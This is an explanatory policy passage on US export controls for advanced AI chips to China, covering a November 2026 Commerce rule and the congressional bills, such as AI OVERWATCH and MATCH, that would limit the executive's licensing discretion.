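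The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s. Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers across several sites. The rule also covers later changes, such as when an operator takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

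The rule set new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand after Lutnick found that they posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS cited ECRA to skip advance notice and comment, as it had when loosening the H200 policy ten months earlier, but this time it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The H200 policy stayed in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

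BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. That statement was unusual because the Treasury is not among the departments that the commerce secretary must consult under ECRA. It is not conclusive evidence of who drafted the rule, since BIS may have wanted to distance itself from a rule its leaders had resisted. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing the rule.

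Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, also report evidence of a struggle inside the administration. Their six sources said that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, had resisted each time. By their account, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China at the November meeting and, after Trump had decided to go ahead, offered to "develop some options and come back". The sources seem to have been largely Lutnick's opponents. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

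Bessent publicly confirmed part of this account. The US is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reported Bessent as saying that four departments and offices had wanted to restrict the company for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law extremely seriously. Bessent also said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100, according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Trump's approval of the H200, a more advanced chip, less than a year earlier. Officials who wanted to delay could reasonably have said that the president's instructions were unclear.

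The November rule suggests that the president can have other departments write what BIS publishes. But Commerce has much practical control over timing. If the reports are right, the president made the decision in May and Commerce's leaders held it up until mid-November, when a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed made further delay damaging. Even then, the administration issued the rule through BIS, under ECRA, with a finding by Lutnick about the five countries. On 20 November Trump said he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick, who remained in charge of the department that issues the licences.

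## How has Congress tried to take decisions back from BIS?

In August 2025 Congress enacted the transparency law, which makes BIS report each year on some licence applications. Lawmakers then turned to stronger bills that would settle some licensing questions by law and make BIS justify other approvals before granting them. By early December 2026 three of these bills were close to being added to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, but none had become law.

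### Buyer priority and a freeze

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted in 2025, would have left licensing with BIS. But it would have required chipmakers to offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). When American demand exceeds supply, such a rule can work as a ban, because American customers can buy all the chips before any are sold to China.

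The Senate passed GAIN in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), but senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin is weak evidence of support for GAIN itself. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led an effort to remove it. In November, Caputo and Curi reported that the White House legislative office had joined him.

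House and Senate negotiators left GAIN out in December. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025) describes a measure they included, which authorises the administration to bar American investment in Chinese AI and advanced computing. Congress therefore gave the executive another power over technology and China. A month later BIS put a condition similar to GAIN's into its H200 rule, but BIS can remove that condition by regulation.

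Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025. For 30 months, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for any AI chip more advanced than those that buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could already get. After that, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before any rule change took effect, according to Al Jazeera's *US senators unveil bill to keep Trump from allowing AI chip sales* (2025). During the 30 months, BIS could still have tightened its rules, but it could not have approved the H200, which Trump decided to allow in December 2025.

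### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025. His first draft would have required notifying Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips were at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In January 2026 his committee approved a stronger version that would also ban selling adversaries the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200.

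In June Mast offered a detailed version as an amendment to the House defence bill. Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) divides data-centre chips into two groups:

- "Covered" chips include those with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, at least 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2. A chip also qualifies if it has fast enough memory or connections to other chips, for example a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second.
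- "Restricted" chips have a total processing performance of at least 21,000, or at least 1,600 with a density of 21. Any chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it meets one of the three computing tests for covered chips.

Most of these numbers came from BIS. The computing tests for covered chips follow its 2023 rule, and 21,000 is the limit below which it began allowing case-by-case review in January 2026. Mast was mainly trying to stop BIS from changing its own limits.

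The amendment would require BIS to refuse every licence for a restricted chip if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered in a "country of concern", meaning China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state designates. It contains no presidential waiver.

The cut-off date is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20, but it would not stop every such design. A new chip with the H20's score of 2,368 and density of 2.9 would fall just outside the restricted group. If it had fast memory, it would be a covered chip, but BIS could still license it.

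For a covered chip such as the H200, BIS would have to send the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it. The period would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within the first 30 days, BIS could not issue the licence.

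BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm national security, the supply of chips to Americans or the U.S. lead in total computing power, and that the government had no information indicating that the buyer had supported, or would support, the military or surveillance efforts of a country of concern. BIS would find it hard to certify the last point for approved H200 buyers that the Defense Department links to the Chinese military, such as Tencent. An administration determined to sell might sign anyway, but it would have to give the committees the analysis behind its certifications.

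The amendment would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and require BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration eager to allow sales could end the freeze quickly by submitting it.

For 24 months after Commerce submitted the strategy, no official could change the statutory thresholds. After that, the head of BIS could change them if four conditions were met:

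- the change would have no adverse impact on national security;
- the commerce secretary consulted the two committees at least 30 days before it took effect;
- the departments updated the strategy;
- a majority of the interagency licensing committee voted for the change.

The last condition would take real power from Commerce, which in ordinary licensing disputes chooses the official who makes the first decision. The ban on Blackwell chips in Mast's amendment has no end date, although news reports often describe it as a two-year ban. The two years are how long officials must wait before they may redraw the line.

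One part of the bill would loosen controls. Approved American cloud companies could send covered chips to data centres in most other countries without a licence if they kept ownership and control of the chips. The companies would also have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Khawam thinks the aim is to encourage friendly countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology.

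### Would notice stop a sale?

Mast took the notice procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, under which the executive has notified Congress of major weapons sales since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that act, but none has blocked a sale, largely because the president can veto them.

Chip sales would probably be at least as hard to stop. Under Mast's amendment, a resolution would have to become law within 30 days, including the ten days, not counting Sundays, that the Constitution gives a president to sign or veto it. The amendment also has no fast-track procedure, so leaders in either chamber could keep a resolution from reaching a vote. Congress could pass an ordinary law against a sale later, but by then the chips might be in China.

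Arms-sale notices have had more effect through a custom that is not in the statute. Before formally notifying Congress, the State Department lets committee staff review a proposed sale in confidence, usually for 20 to 40 days. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. Khawam explains that presidents tolerate this because it spares them public fights over foreign partners and makes Congress less likely to pass stricter laws. But presidents can ignore the custom, as the Trump administration did in February 2025 when it went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold.

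OVERWATCH would not create this confidential stage, and an administration that opposes the bill has little reason to offer one. Notice alone probably wouldn't have prevented the H200 sales, but it would have made BIS tell Congress the buyers and quantities before approving the sales, which could have changed the politics around companies such as Tencent. The ban on restricted chips is much stronger than notice because it takes effect without a further vote.

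### Making BIS act

The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, the other two bills close to joining the defence bill, deal with things BIS has not done. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could detect smuggling. Nvidia itself announced on 30 November 2026 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A statute would also apply to other chipmakers, and Nvidia could not drop the requirement when political pressure eased.

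The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) concerns chipmaking machines, on which BIS has left the Netherlands and Japan to run their own controls. The bill would give allies a deadline, reportedly 150 days in the latest version, to match American limits on sales to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines. Earlier drafts would also have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Negotiators have reportedly replaced the ban with a requirement for American permission, which would give some of the decision back to the executive branch.

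A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would expand the executive's power. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes it as giving Commerce tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Like the ENFORCE Act of 2024, it is based on the view that BIS has too little authority. BIS's November 2026 rule already covers part of the same problem.

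### The case against statutory limits, and the replies

Some opponents say OVERWATCH would intrude on the president's control of foreign policy. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an attack on presidential authority. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Freifeld's *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. She was one of about a dozen conservative influencers who attacked the bill in similar terms within two days, and two of them made the same typing error. Mast blamed Nvidia's "paid minions", though Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

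The history of arms sales also counts against the constitutional argument. Courts have never struck down the joint-resolution procedure for arms sales, and Congress has long banned weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism, subject to a presidential waiver. The better version of the objection is that a president who may not license Blackwell chips cannot use them to bargain with Beijing. Supporters would presumably see that as an advantage, since they don't want these chips in a trade deal.

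Khawam worries that a ban can outlast the reasons for it. He would prefer notice and review for the most powerful chips as well, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, because a president could then quietly withdraw a sale that Congress opposed. The history of commercial satellites supports this concern somewhat. A 1998 law took them out of Commerce's control, and Congress did not give the president back the power to reverse that change until January 2013.

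The bill's supporters can point to the provision for revising the thresholds. The ban would also restrict BIS in only one direction, since the agency would keep its general power under ECRA to control more chips and could still respond to a new workaround like Nvidia's A800 in 2022. Khawam's alternative depends on an executive that treats objections from Congress as legitimate, and he concedes that the drafters probably felt they could not assume this.

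The third objection is lost sales. Nvidia's immediate loss from a Blackwell ban looks small, because the administration does not allow those sales now and the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But Khawam estimates that Nvidia could lose a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips arrive. Some AI developers support restrictions anyway. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", though his company competes with the Chinese firms that would buy the chips.

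ASML has more existing business at stake. It expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Before the reported compromise on servicing, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). The bill would impose much of its cost on allies whose cooperation Washington needs.

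But MATCH strengthens the case for OVERWATCH. Sacks argues that refusing to sell chips pushes China to make its own, but China would find this harder if its factories could not buy or maintain the chipmaking machines. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. If he is right, the two bills make more sense together than either does alone.

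### The route to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved OVERWATCH on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In February, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the Senate bill she was preparing with Banks a "re-work" of GAIN, Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported. OVERWATCH had more support in committee than GAIN's history might have suggested, but it still had to pass both chambers.

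In July, senators put OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into a proposed package of changes to the Senate defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that this version cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The defence bill had already stalled on 14 July, when Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost.

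The Nvidia controversy in November gave the measures new momentum. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that there was a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, backed an investigation into Huang's influence on chip policy (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The case made it harder for Republican leaders to oppose the bills, although it did not show that the bills were well designed, and most of their supporters had backed them for months.

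Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Later that day his committee questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill the year before and accused Huang of now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

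The negotiated version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal, whose account draws partly on Bloomberg. It would still give Congress 30 days to block other licences. It also adds language from Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

Negotiators cut the wait from 24 months to 18, which could give the Trump administration much more time to change the thresholds. If the bill became law in late December 2026, Commerce submitted its strategy at once, and the final text kept the timetable in Mast's amendment, officials would have almost seven months to change them before Trump's term ends in January 2029, rather than about three weeks.

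Congressional leaders were expected to release the defence bill within days of Scott's announcement. In mid-July the administration had taken no public position on the three chip measures. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark on 20 November that the proper restrictions were already in place suggests little enthusiasm for new ones. GAIN was dropped from the previous year's bill at this stage, after White House lobbying. If the three measures stay in the bill, Trump could stop them only by vetoing all of it, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.
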